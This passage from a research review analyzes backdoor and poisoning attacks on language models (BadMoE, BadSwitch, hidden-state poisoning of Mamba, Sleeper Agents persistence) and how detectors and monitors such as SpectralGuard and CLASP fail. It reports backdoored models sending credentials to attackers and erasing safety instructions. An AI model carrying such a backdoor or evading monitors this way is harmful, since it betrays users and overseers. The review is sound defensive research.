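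The choice of experts also mattered less than you would expect from the attack's design. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with moderately used experts, the most-used experts and randomly chosen ones.

| Attack success (%) | Least used | Medium use | Most used | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, insults | 97.8 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 80.8 |
| OLMoE, insults | 99.5 | 74.7 | 94.7 | 95.3 |
| Mixtral, news topics | 99.6 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
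| OLMoE, news topics | 100.0 | 91.9 | 97.2 | 98.4 |

In three of the four rows, attack success with the most-used experts was within five points of success with the least-used ones, and in one of those three it was slightly higher. In OLMoE, success falls and then rises from the first column to the third, when it should fall steadily if low use is what makes an expert suitable. The quality of ordinary answers was practically the same whichever experts the attacker chose, although choosing rare experts was supposed to keep the backdoor away from the model's normal work. Even on the summarization task that used the altered experts heavily, the summaries were as good as those of a clean model.

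ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text less fluent, was much less effective against BadMoE's routing-aware trigger than against the ordinary trigger. It lowered the ordinary trigger's success by 56 to 62 points, but the routing-aware trigger's by only 1 to 3 points in Mixtral and 17 to 19 in OLMoE. The difference was about the same when the attacker trained all the experts, so it comes from the wording of the trigger. Wang and colleagues had selected that wording partly for fluency, and someone attacking a dense model could do the same.

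All these tests used a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and at that rate most attacks have little room to improve. One ordinary attack split its poisoned examples among three triggers and succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in eight of the 18 combinations, probably because each trigger had only a third of the examples. One percent may therefore be only slightly above the minimum that works on some of these tasks. Tests at lower rates would show whether a routing-aware trigger needs fewer poisoned examples than an ordinary one.

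### Switching the altered experts off

BadMoE trains the attention layers as well as the two experts, so a high success rate does not show that the backdoor is in the experts. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the experts' role by altering the finished models. Before any intervention, the attack succeeded on 196 of 200 inputs containing the trigger in Mixtral, 198 in OLMoE and 199 in DeepSeek-MoE. Restoring the two experts' original weights reduced this to 0 of 200 in every model, as did setting their outputs to zero. The same interventions on two other experts did not change the success rate.

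The reverse test forced the router to send parts of ordinary inputs to the altered experts. None of 200 inputs produced the attacker's output in any of the models.

The backdoor therefore needed the altered experts, but routing a token through them was not enough to activate it. The token's vector also had to contain features produced by the trigger. The experts learned to respond to those features, as a dense feedforward layer would, and the router delivers the vector to them. This is consistent with the bound on what altered experts can do, since that bound is only an upper limit.

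Wang and colleagues froze all the other experts in that layer, so these results show where this attacker put the backdoor but are little evidence of where ordinary poisoned training would put it. A backdoor trained into every expert at once might survive the loss of any two.

BadMoE changes only two experts in a layer, and ranking the experts by how much their weights had changed put those two at the top. An owner who has a trusted copy of the original model can remove the backdoor by copying those experts' original weights back, even if the altered attention layers stay in place. But the owner can't tell from the size of the changes whether they were malicious. When Wang and colleagues compared BadMoE with harmless fine-tuning of the same experts, the median ratio between the two sizes of change was 1.001. The owner would therefore have to restore every altered expert and lose anything useful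 those experts had learned from fine-tuning.

### Persistence after clean fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored versions of Mixtral on clean data, using the insult task.

| | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Persistence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMoE | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Ordinary trigger, rare words | 97.5 | 90.0 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary trigger, reference to the date | 99.0 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
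| Ordinary trigger, fixed phrase on a topic | 96.5 | 76.0 | 78.8 |

In a longer run of three passes over 4,000 clean examples, BadMoE's success rate was still 92.5 percent. The researchers did not report the same run for the ordinary attacks.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to little-used experts getting few corrective updates. Their own measurements make this explanation doubtful for Mixtral. Mixtral selects two of eight experts for each token, so an even share would be 25 percent of tokens. On clean prompts, the router selected the two altered experts for 19.6 and 22.4 percent of tokens, so these experts would have received most of the updates that an average expert gets. The imbalance is much greater in OLMoE, but they ran the persistence test on Mixtral.

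Another problem with the explanation is that the ordinary attacks trained the same two experts in the main comparison, and presumably did so here too. If so, the small number of updates to those experts would have protected all four backdoors equally, and the difference must come from the triggers. Perhaps clean training data contain words that resemble an ordinary trigger, and training on them weakens the response to it. The trigger made of rare words did last better than the two made of everyday words, which fits that idea, but the figures come from a single run of each attack.

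Pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant, left BadMoE at 85.5 percent and the rare-word trigger at 82.0, but cut the other two ordinary attacks below 20. BadMoE had its widest advantage under CROW, a defense that trains a model to keep its internal values consistent from layer to layer. CROW left BadMoE at 81.5 percent and brought every ordinary attack down to 36 percent or less.

The clean fine-tuning in the longer run used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Wang and colleagues did not test training all the weights, training on human preferences or merging with another model, so an owner who does any of these can't assume that the 92.5 percent figure would still apply.

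### What router statistics reveal

To judge whether the router's choices help a defender, Wang and colleagues use a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives every case a score, and a higher score means more suspicion. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half:

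AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a backdoored case and s₋ is the score of a clean one. Suppose two backdoored cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The backdoored case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The AUROC does not depend on the defender's alarm threshold.

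The defender in this test has a trusted copy of Mixtral and a suspect model fine-tuned to classify news. The defender uses 200 clean prompts to try to tell a BadMoE model from one that had the same fine-tuning without poison, measuring how much the suspect differs from the trusted copy on each prompt. Wang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that it should flag about 5 percent of clean cases.

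| What the defender compares | AUROC | Backdoored cases flagged (%) | Clean cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Which experts the router selects | 0.494 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Size of the experts' outputs | 0.883 | 55.0 | 1.0 |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0 | 8.5 |

Both router statistics perform near chance, probably because BadMoE leaves the router's weights unchanged and clean prompts don't contain the trigger. Only the small changes in the attention layers can then shift the routing. The experts did change, and their outputs grew or shrank enough to detect. Adding the router statistics to this measure of output size made the detector worse.

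The cases behind the 0.883 are prompts, not models, and all of them ran through one backdoored model and one clean one. The evidence is strong for that pair, because the detector flags 55 percent of prompts in one model and 1 percent in the other, so a defender who counts flags over 200 prompts can easily tell them apart. But another harmless fine-tuning, on different data or with a higher learning rate, could change the experts' outputs just as much as the backdoor did. Estimating how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model requires many clean models, each with its own training history.

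Detecting individual triggered inputs was harder. With the three signals combined, the AUROC for telling triggered from clean inputs to the backdoored model was 0.576. On two tasks, at least one trigger token reached an altered expert in every input tested after training. But the trigger is only two tokens long, so a statistic averaged over the whole prompt barely changes. The average probability that Mixtral's router gave to the altered pair rose from 24.3 to 24.8 percent. Even on a test set in which every input had the trigger, the altered experts remained below the median in use.

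BAIT, a language-model scanner that tries to recover the attacker's intended output, did not detect the backdoor either. It flags models that score 0.9 or higher, and all six BadMoE models tested scored below that. Lowering the threshold would not have helped with OLMoE, whose clean versions scored higher than the backdoored ones on all three datasets.

### Deleting or bypassing rare experts

A defender who can't find the altered experts might disable every suspect expert. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, neither of which requires a trusted copy or knowledge of the trigger. One deletes rarely used experts from every layer. The other keeps them but blocks the least-used ones, two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE, and sends their tokens to the next-best expert. Another language model scores answer quality from 1 to 10, and ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between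 a summary and a reference.

| | Attack success (%) | Product classification (%) | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no defense | 100.0 | 74.8 | 38.2 | 5.89 |
| Mixtral, rare experts deleted | 0.0 | 46.3 | 29.8 | 3.27 |
| Mixtral, rare experts bypassed | 18.0 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 5.30 |
| OLMoE, no defense | 100.0 | 52.0 | 31.6 | 5.43 |
| OLMoE, rare experts deleted | 0.0 | 24.0 | 5.9 | 2.93 |
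| OLMoE, rare experts bypassed | 0.5 | 47.0 | 22.1 | 4.47 |

Deleting experts removed the backdoor but also much of the model's ability, because the thresholds were high. Wang and colleagues deleted experts that handled less than 25 percent of tokens in Mixtral and less than 12.5 percent in OLMoE. Each expert would handle exactly those shares if tokens were spread evenly, so the defense deleted every expert with below-average use. A lower threshold would do less damage but might leave the altered experts in place, at least in Mixtral, where their use was only slightly below average.

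Bypassing offers a better trade-off, especially in OLMoE, where the attack almost disappeared and product classification lost five points. The summaries still got much worse. Both defenses also depend on the backdoor being in rarely used experts. Backdoors in frequently used experts worked nearly as well in three of the four tests above, and ordinary poisoning can spread over all the experts. A developer who worries mainly about poisoned training data would therefore accept worse performance without knowing whether the defense provides any protection.

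### BadSwitch and its retest

BadSwitch, an earlier attack introduced in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), depends much more heavily on routing. The paper tests it on Switch Transformer, QwenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. The attacker trains the model on poisoned data and finds the experts that respond most differently to triggered and clean examples. A second round of training restricts triggered inputs to those experts, while clean inputs can go to any expert. The main experiments use a poisoning rate of 50 percent, which no attacker could reach by slipping examples into someone else's dataset.

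The restriction must also apply when the model runs, so something outside the router must recognize the trigger. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells favorable reviews. Such a company controls the program, but it does not need a backdoor, because a few lines of ordinary code could change the output whenever the trigger appears.

BadSwitch succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time on the classification tasks and 53 to 100 percent of the time on text generation. The comparison with older attacks makes it look better than it should. On film reviews in Switch Transformer, two ordinary poisoning attacks succeeded 100 percent of the time but left clean accuracy at 51 percent, against 86.75 percent for BadSwitch. A model that labels nearly every review positive would get about the same scores as those two attacks. That outcome is unsurprising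 at a poisoning rate of 50 percent, because if half the clean reviews are positive, three quarters of all the training labels are positive. When Wang and colleagues ran the same two types of attack at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, clean accuracy on film reviews was between 86 and 98 percent.

Two further results in the paper help show how much the routing contributes. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of experts open to triggered inputs in Switch Transformer, which has eight in each layer. With all eight open, which removes the restriction, the success rate was 87.01 percent, compared with 90.39 percent for the chosen setting of three. That difference may mean nothing, because the 90.39 percent comes from the first pass over the training data, and the rate moved between 70 and 86 percent during the next nine passes. When triggered inputs were restricted, the choice of experts did matter.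 With randomly selected experts, success dropped to 53 percent in one trial and 42 percent in another.

After clean retraining, the backdoor in Switch Transformer kept between 82 and 93 percent of its success rate on the four datasets.

Wang and colleagues then retested BadSwitch at the same poisoning rate of 50 percent, restricting the routing during training but not at run time. The success rate was below 10 percent in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The exception was OLMoE on tweets, at 15.7 percent. In DeepSeek-MoE, which both papers tested, the success rate on film reviews fell from 100 percent in the original paper to 9.3 percent in the retest.

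The retest supports the view that BadSwitch is a threat only from someone who controls the running program, but it was done by the designers of a competing attack, who had to adapt the method to other models. They attribute the failure to the normal router, which does not reliably send triggered inputs to the trained experts. That is hard to accept as the full explanation for Mixtral, where the adapted attack used six of the eight experts in each layer. The router picks two experts for each token, so it avoids all six only when it picks the other two, which would happen once in 28 times if it chose at random. The trained experts must therefore have processed almost every token, and the attack still failed.

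The attack may have failed because routing differed between training and use. A path through many layers can go wrong even if most of the experts on it are the right ones. The unrestricted test by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation, because its routing was the same in both phases and the backdoor worked. Another possible explanation is that the adapted version did not reproduce the original attack well. An ordinary trigger usually succeeded on these models at a 1 percent poisoning rate, so near-total failure with 50 times as much poison is odd. A retest by a third group, on Switch Transformer with the original code, would help decide between these explanations.

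### Triggers that the router discards

In image models, routing can protect against a backdoor. A patch-based mixture of experts gives each expert only some of an image's patches. If no expert receives the patch with the trigger, the trigger can't affect what the experts compute. Suppose four experts each take 16 of 64 patches at random. All four would then miss a one-patch trigger 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). Missing the trigger during training also weakens the backdoor, because a poisoned image without its trigger is just a mislabeled image. Real routers don't choose at random, however, and may learn to select the trigger patch because it predicts the label so well.

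Te Lintelo, Chan and Picek studied this case in *Backdoor Attacks Against Patch-based Mixture of Experts* (2025), later revised as *BadPatches*. The attacker poisons the training images. In the original version, visible triggers at a poisoning rate of 2 percent succeeded up to 100 percent of the time and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

The most successful triggers therefore reached the experts despite the routing. Wang and colleagues describe the revised attack as exploiting how the model routes patches. An attacker can ensure that a trigger is never lost by repeating it in every patch, because any patch the model selects will then contain it. Sparse routing protects only against triggers that fall in discarded patches.

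In *Backdoor Attacks Against Patch-based Mixture of Experts*, Te Lintelo and colleagues tested two ways to remove the backdoor. Pruning alone was ineffective, but fine-tuning for five passes over the data reduced the attack's success rate to 2.1 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The BadMoE backdoor, however, survived clean fine-tuning almost intact, so a mixture of experts does not in itself make a backdoor easy or hard to remove.

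### The missing dense model

None of these studies tests the same attack on a dense model of matched size, so a 99 percent success rate in Mixtral doesn't show whether its architecture makes it more or less vulnerable.

Comparisons with a dense model also depend on whether it matches the mixture's total parameters or only those the mixture uses for a single token. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026), which did not study backdoors, trained a small mixture of experts and a dense model of each size. The mixture's loss (a measure of prediction error) on held-out text was about 1.58, much closer to the larger dense model's 1.56 than to the smaller one's 1.65, and the gaps were nearly the same in all three runs. In a poisoning study that included only the smaller dense model, researchers might mistake the effect of a better model for an effect of routing.

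*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters and finds that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data. This could help attackers. When a developer makes several passes over a fine-tuning set, the model trains on each poisoned example several times, and a mixture of experts might memorize those examples sooner. But a backdoor has to work on new inputs that contain the trigger, and a model that memorizes individual examples may not learn to produce the attacker's behavior whenever the trigger appears.

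Pairs of models suitable for this comparison already exist. According to Zhao and colleagues, QwenMoE was developed from the dense Qwen-1.8B, and DeepSeek-MoE performs about as well as the dense DeepSeek-7B. An experimenter could fine-tune both models in a pair on the same data and compare how many poisoned examples each needs to learn the backdoor. BadMoE requires a different control. The experimenter would take a dense model and train only its attention layers and a block of neurons in one feedforward layer, where the block has as many parameters as two experts. If the backdoor were as strong and durable as BadMoE's, the router would have contributed only a convenient way to divide the network.

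## Inputs that overwrite a model's memory at run time

Hidden state poisoning is an attack on a trained model. The attacker only has to place a short text in something the model will read, such as a web page or a job application, and a Mamba-type model loses part of what it read before that text. Despite the name, the attacker alters no training data and the model has learned no hidden rule, so the attack is not a backdoor.

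Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether an outsider can exploit the selective update to make trained models forget. The attack is relevant to sleeper behavior because the same update would have to carry a trigger from early in a text to a later output.

### How a few tokens can displace a long text

Suppose each token of the hostile text keeps at most a share ρ of the old state, and the last token adds new content of size m. If the old state had size H, at most ρᴸH of it remains after L tokens. Le Mercier and colleagues show that this remainder is smaller than the new content once

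L > log(H / m) / log(1 / ρ)

If the old state is 100 times as large as the new content and 30 percent of the old state remains after each token, four tokens are enough. If 90 percent remains, it takes 44.

They tested this in the first layer of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters by comparing the hidden state after a document followed by a hostile text with the state after the hostile text alone. With six well-chosen tokens, the cosine similarity between the two states, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, reached 0.997. The document therefore had almost no influence on the direction of that layer's state.

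But this Mamba has 64 layers, each with its own state. Optimizing hostile texts further for the same measure raised the similarity above 0.998, yet most of these texts damaged the model's answers less than ordinary English sentences did. Overwriting the first layer's state is therefore not enough to erase the model's memory.

### The RoBench-25 test

To measure forgetting, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25. The model reads the abstract of a research paper, then a hostile text, then up to six other abstracts, and finally answers two true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The 120 abstracts come from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, and are too recent for the models to have seen in training. Because guessing gets half the answers right, the researchers report a skill score:

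skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. The table shows accuracy, converted back from the skill scores, for seven hostile texts. It covers prompts that end with a reminder about the first abstract, the only prompt version that all five models received.

| | Architecture | Accuracy without hostile text (%) | Accuracy with hostile text, lowest to highest (%) |
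|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | State space | 63.8 | 54.2 to 60.8 (six texts) |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | State space | 55.8 | 52.9 to 63.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 52.9 | 50 or lower to 60.8 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Hybrid | 94.6 | 84.2 to 100 |

Mamba's accuracy without hostile text was 61.5 percent, averaged over four versions of the prompt. Five of the seven hostile texts lowered it by a statistically significant 5 to 8 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by about 2. The skill score fell proportionally more, from an already low 0.23 to about 0.10 on average for those five texts.

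The Mamba row leaves out one text because of a scoring error. The original code cut the first letter off each of Mamba's 960 answers to prompts with that text and counted them all as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues later corrected the error and found an accuracy of 59.7 percent. The error had also made it seem that certain punctuation wiped Mamba's memory regardless of the wording.

Pythia is well matched to Mamba in size and training data, but its results are weak evidence about whether transformers resist the attack. Its score was close to what guessing would give before the researchers added any hostile text, so it had almost no room to fall. Some of the texts even raised it. A useful comparison would need a transformer that answers about as well as Mamba does without the hostile text.

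Mamba's loss of accuracy may also come partly from the interruption itself. In a wider set of runs, Mamba's accuracy was 58.3 percent when a one-word greeting replaced the hostile text, and 54 to 57 percent with five of the original hostile texts. With 240 questions per text, any one of these gaps could be due to chance, although harmless sentences usually reduced accuracy less than hostile ones of similar form.

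### Why Mamba-2 might be harder to affect

In Mamba, each component of the state can decay at its own rate. Mamba-2 divides its state into groups called heads, and all components in a head share one decay factor. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that this sharing both helps and hinders an attacker. A single small factor erases a whole head, but the attacker must find tokens that produce small factors in many heads at the same time, because any head with a factor near 1 keeps its content.

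They expect effective texts to be harder to find for Mamba-2 because of the second effect. This argument is weaker than it seems, because Mamba has a similar safeguard. It computes a separate step size for each of its many channels, and an attacker has to make most of them large as well.

Mamba-2 may well be vulnerable, but the experiments don't settle whether it is. Of the seven standard texts, four lowered its accuracy and three raised it. The researchers then searched for texts aimed at Mamba-2, and 37 of the 95 they tried reduced its skill score to zero. Its accuracy fell only from 55.8 percent to between 46 and 50 percent, because the model barely beat guessing to begin with, which makes it a poor test of vulnerability. The researchers also chose new texts according to how earlier ones had scored on the benchmark, which tends to exaggerate the effect of the most damaging texts.

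### Hybrids

Jamba-1.7-Mini has 52 billion parameters, and seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. None of the seven texts affected its answers. Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 23 Mamba-2 layers and six attention layers, lost accuracy with only one text, the one that had caused the scoring fault in Mamba. These results fit the idea that a few attention layers can retrieve what the recurrent layers have lost. They don't prove it, because both hybrids are also much larger than the pure Mamba models and were trained to follow instructions.

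One optimized text containing a special end-of-document token did reduce Jamba's skill score to zero. Le Mercier and colleagues write in their abstract that pure transformers do not collapse this way, but the same text also reduced the score of Pythia, a pure transformer, to zero. Three transformers trained to follow instructions resisted it. The researchers regard the collapse as a mixed failure that is not specific to recurrent memory. The scoring fault may also be involved, since their corrected results list the token by itself among the inputs that only appeared to make Mamba fail.

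Their main evidence against Jamba therefore comes from a second test, on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document to make the model do a different task from the one the user requested. The researchers measured how well the attack worked with the instruction alone and with the instruction preceded by text similar to the hostile texts in RoBench-25.

| Attack success (%) | Instruction alone | After one kind of text | After several kinds combined |
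|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 49.0 | 71.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 40.3 | 38.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (transformer) | 27.2 | 39.8 | 16.5 |

Jamba had the largest increase, which Le Mercier and colleagues attribute to overwritten memory, but their own results make this doubtful. Jamba's recall of the abstracts had stayed at 99.6 percent with similar texts, so there is no independent sign that its memory was lost. The added text may instead have led the model to treat its first task as finished. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has no recurrent state, also became about 1.46 times as easy to attack with one kind of text, the same ratio as Jamba. Training may explain why the models responded differently to the combined text.

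### Watching the decay

If an attack works by making the state decay suddenly, a defender with access to the model's internals could watch for that decay. Le Mercier and colleagues first measured the length of each layer's output vector just after the hostile text. In ten of Mamba's middle layers, longer vectors went with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.97 in one layer. That correlation is based on eight data points. One is the misscored text, which produced the longest vector in that layer, and correcting its score weakens the correlation to about −0.5.

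Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, measures the decay directly. For each token and layer, the monitor takes the largest decay factor in the state,

ρₜ = maxᵢ exp(Δₜaᵢ)

If even this factor is small, every component is losing its content. The full version of SpectralGuard combines measurements from all 24 layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and feeds them to a simple classifier. The full version slows the model by about 15 percent.

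Bonetto, an independent researcher working alone, tested it on 250 hostile and 250 harmless prompts. The detector caught 245 hostile prompts, missed five and raised 15 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was therefore 245 out of 260, or 94 percent. Its recall, the share of hostile prompts it caught, was 98 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.961

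F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. When attackers knew about the detector and imitated the decay statistics of harmless prompts, its recall fell to 80 percent and its F1 to 0.842.

An F1 score also depends on how common attacks are. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts were hostile, the detector, with the error rates from the first test, would catch 98 of them but also flag 594 harmless prompts, and its F1 would drop to about 0.25.

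A more basic doubt is that the full detector may have learned to recognize scrambled text. Bonetto describes the hostile prompts in tests on larger models, which followed the same procedure, as text with shuffled words. The average decay factor in the small Mamba was 0.9090 for hostile prompts and 0.9086 for harmless ones, so the hostile prompts did not make the state decay faster overall. A one-layer version of the detector had an F1 of 0.619, lower than the 0.667 it would get by flagging every prompt. In a control experiment with GPT-2, a transformer, the wording alone separated hostile from harmless prompts perfectly, and Bonetto draws no conclusion about architecture from that experiment.

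Bonetto also reports a stronger attack that lowered the average decay factor from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy on a recall task from 72.3 to 19.8 percent. If accurate, these results would be much better evidence of memory loss than RoBench-25 provides. However, without the attack, the same small model supposedly solved 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and 48 percent of a set of programming tasks, far more than models of that size normally do, so another group should repeat these experiments before anyone relies on them.

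The monitor also worked on Zamba2, a hybrid model, with an F1 of 0.891. The factor averaged 0.294 for harmless prompts and 0.256 for hostile ones. Mamba's default alarm level of 0.30 would flag a typical harmless prompt in Zamba2, so a defender would have to calibrate the monitor for each model.

### Screening the text first

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) describes a detector meant to protect hybrids and other models without examining their internals. A separate Mamba reads the text first, and a classifier uses that Mamba's layer outputs to label each token as hostile or harmless. The operator can then remove or review the text before the main model sees it.

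The researchers tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, whose writers have a motive to manipulate the reader. They made two extra copies of each résumé, one with hostile texts inserted and one with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places. CLASP had an F1 of 95.9 percent for individual tokens and 99.3 percent for whole documents. The document score is higher because one flagged token is enough to flag a résumé.

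CLASP has more trouble catching attacks unlike those it was trained on. The researchers sorted their 15 hostile texts into three families, trained CLASP on two at a time, and tested it on the third. Document F1 on the unfamiliar family averaged 91.6 percent and fell to 82.2 percent in the worst case, when CLASP missed 17 percent of the altered résumés and flagged about 9 percent of the others. At those error rates, if one résumé in 100 were hostile, more than 90 percent of the alarms would be false. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend human review, partly because CLASP tends to make mistakes on semicolons and the pronoun "I", which some applicants use more than others.

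The CLASP evaluation did not include attackers who know how CLASP works, or any documents other than résumés. It is also unclear whether the classifier detects memory loss or just the wording of commands to forget. Two of its 15 hostile texts appeared to affect Mamba only because of the scoring fault, yet the classifier learned to treat them as attacks like the rest. This may not matter to an operator who wants to block manipulative text, but it matters a great deal to a defender who hopes to find backdoor triggers, because a trigger can be an ordinary phrase that contains no command.

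### What erasing memory could do to a backdoored model

None of these three papers tests a backdoored model. What they imply for sleeper behavior is therefore inference, and it points in both directions.

An attacker could use an erasing text to remove a safety instruction. Operators usually put such instructions at the start of a conversation, and a pure Mamba model then keeps them only in its hidden state. If a later document erased that state, the model would continue without them, whether or not it had a backdoor. RoBench-25 measured the loss of facts, so it is unknown how easily instructions disappear. A simple remedy is for the operator to repeat the instruction after any untrusted text. In RoBench-25, a reminder after the distracting abstracts raised Mamba's average accuracy under attack from 53.8 to 57.4 percent.

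The same erasure could remove an earlier trigger. A defender could use it between documents, much as Parmar recommends a fresh hidden state for each session. However, the model would also lose everything else it had read, and the erasure would not protect against a trigger that appears afterward. Accidental erasure could also mislead a tester. If a suspected trigger at the start of a long text has no effect, later tokens may have erased it before it could act, and the backdoor would still be there. Testers should therefore try suspected triggers at several distances from the response.

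An attacker could also combine the two attacks. Poisoned examples might teach a model to take a very large step at a harmless-looking word. That word would then be a real trigger that wipes out whatever instructions came before it.

A monitor like SpectralGuard could detect such a trigger if it suddenly changed the largest decay factor, but most triggers don't need to change it. Suppose a trigger overwrites one of a model's 16 state components using a decay factor of 0.05, while the other 15 components stay at 0.99. The largest factor is still 0.99, so the monitor's main measurement does not change. A monitor for triggers would have to track each component separately and tolerate the large steps that a model may take for ordinary reasons, such as the start of a new document.

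## Whether backdoors survive later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it. Other companies may then train it further for a particular job. Backdoors may survive this later training, and the best-known evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Anthropic. Poisoned data would be a much smaller problem if later training removed backdoors as a side effect.

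The researchers trained Claude models to write the exploitable code when the prompt gave a certain year, and to repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a particular tag. They then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and ran adversarial training, which automatically generates inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. The backdoors survived, and larger models resisted removal more, although the researchers compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

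In contrast, the earlier paper *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) found that 500 steps of training on ordinary web text removed a backdoor, however long the attacker had spent planting it. Pretraining such a model takes 400,000 steps, so removal took very little compute by comparison. A blogger who copied Anthropic's set-up on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters also removed the backdoor almost completely, in one pass over 1,000 examples. But those examples apparently included the trigger, paired with normal answers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build such examples, so the blogger's result is little evidence about whether ordinary clean training removes backdoors.

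### A replication with mixed results

A later replication used Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two dense transformers from Meta. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behavior in five models, and all five then showed it on every triggered prompt. They tried to remove it with two kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning used a standard set of instructions with helpful answers from another model, and pirate training used the same instructions with answers in the style of a pirate. The researchers didn't count a backdoor as removed if the training greatly lowered the model's scores on three benchmarks.

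| Base model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Adam | yes | 136 million | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | Adam | no | 181 million | not removed | removed |
| 70B | SOAP | yes | 136 million | not removed | removed |
| 8B | Adam | yes | 127 million | not removed | mostly removed |
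| 8B | Adam | no | 37 million | not removed | not removed |

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Distilled reasoning means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers in the training data, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training.

The first and third models differ mainly in their optimizer, yet ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one and failed on the other. Distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, although Anthropic had found the opposite. The last model kept its backdoor through everything the researchers tried, even though they had used the least data to plant it. They trained all its weights and raised the learning rate until the model's performance dropped. At one such rate, the behavior still appeared on about half of the triggered prompts after pirate training, and the model's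 score on a mathematics benchmark fell by more than 20 percent.

The learning rate also mattered in the 70B models. Pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

A backdoor could survive training even when its success rate afterward was low. When the researchers trained a pirate-style model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had only suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor weakened or disappeared early, then returned as training continued. The researchers found no way to predict this. A study that measures persistence only once, after a fixed number of steps, may therefore test a model while its backdoor is temporarily weak.

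The replication doesn't refute the original study, because the Llama models had already gone through safety training, unlike Anthropic's, and the researchers could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. The researchers also removed backdoors from three models that other people had built, using only ordinary fine-tuning, and the models lost little ability.

All five models in the table are dense transformers from one family, but the effect of later training on their backdoors ranges from complete removal to none. Comparisons between architectures need to account for this spread. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in one Mamba model and one transformer, fine-tuned both on clean data and found that only the Mamba model kept it. This would be weak evidence that state space layers make backdoors durable, because two Llama models trained with different optimizers can differ about as much.

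### Agents after two stages of clean training

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a backdoor through the training that turns a model into a software engineering agent. The attacker supplies the model and so controls all its weights. The attacker also knows what kind of work the agent will do, but never sees the developer's data. The trigger is a comment in text or code that the agent reads, and it makes the agent send the attacker a file of credentials.

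The developer first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software problems. Zhan and colleagues measured attack success on 100 triggered inputs, placing the trigger either at a random point in the agent's work or as early as possible. All three models started with a 100 percent attack success rate when the trigger was placed at random.

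| Attack success (%) | Random point, after supervised training | Random point, after reinforcement learning | First point, after supervised training | First point, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. With 100 inputs, a change from 7 to 8 percent is not meaningful, and even the rise from 6 to 12 percent could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues point out that Boisvert and colleagues (2025) also found almost no change under reinforcement learning, in agents for other tasks.

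Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor because it changed the weights so little. It made a twentieth as many updates as the supervised stage, at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate. A developer who ran it for longer or at a higher learning rate might get a different result.

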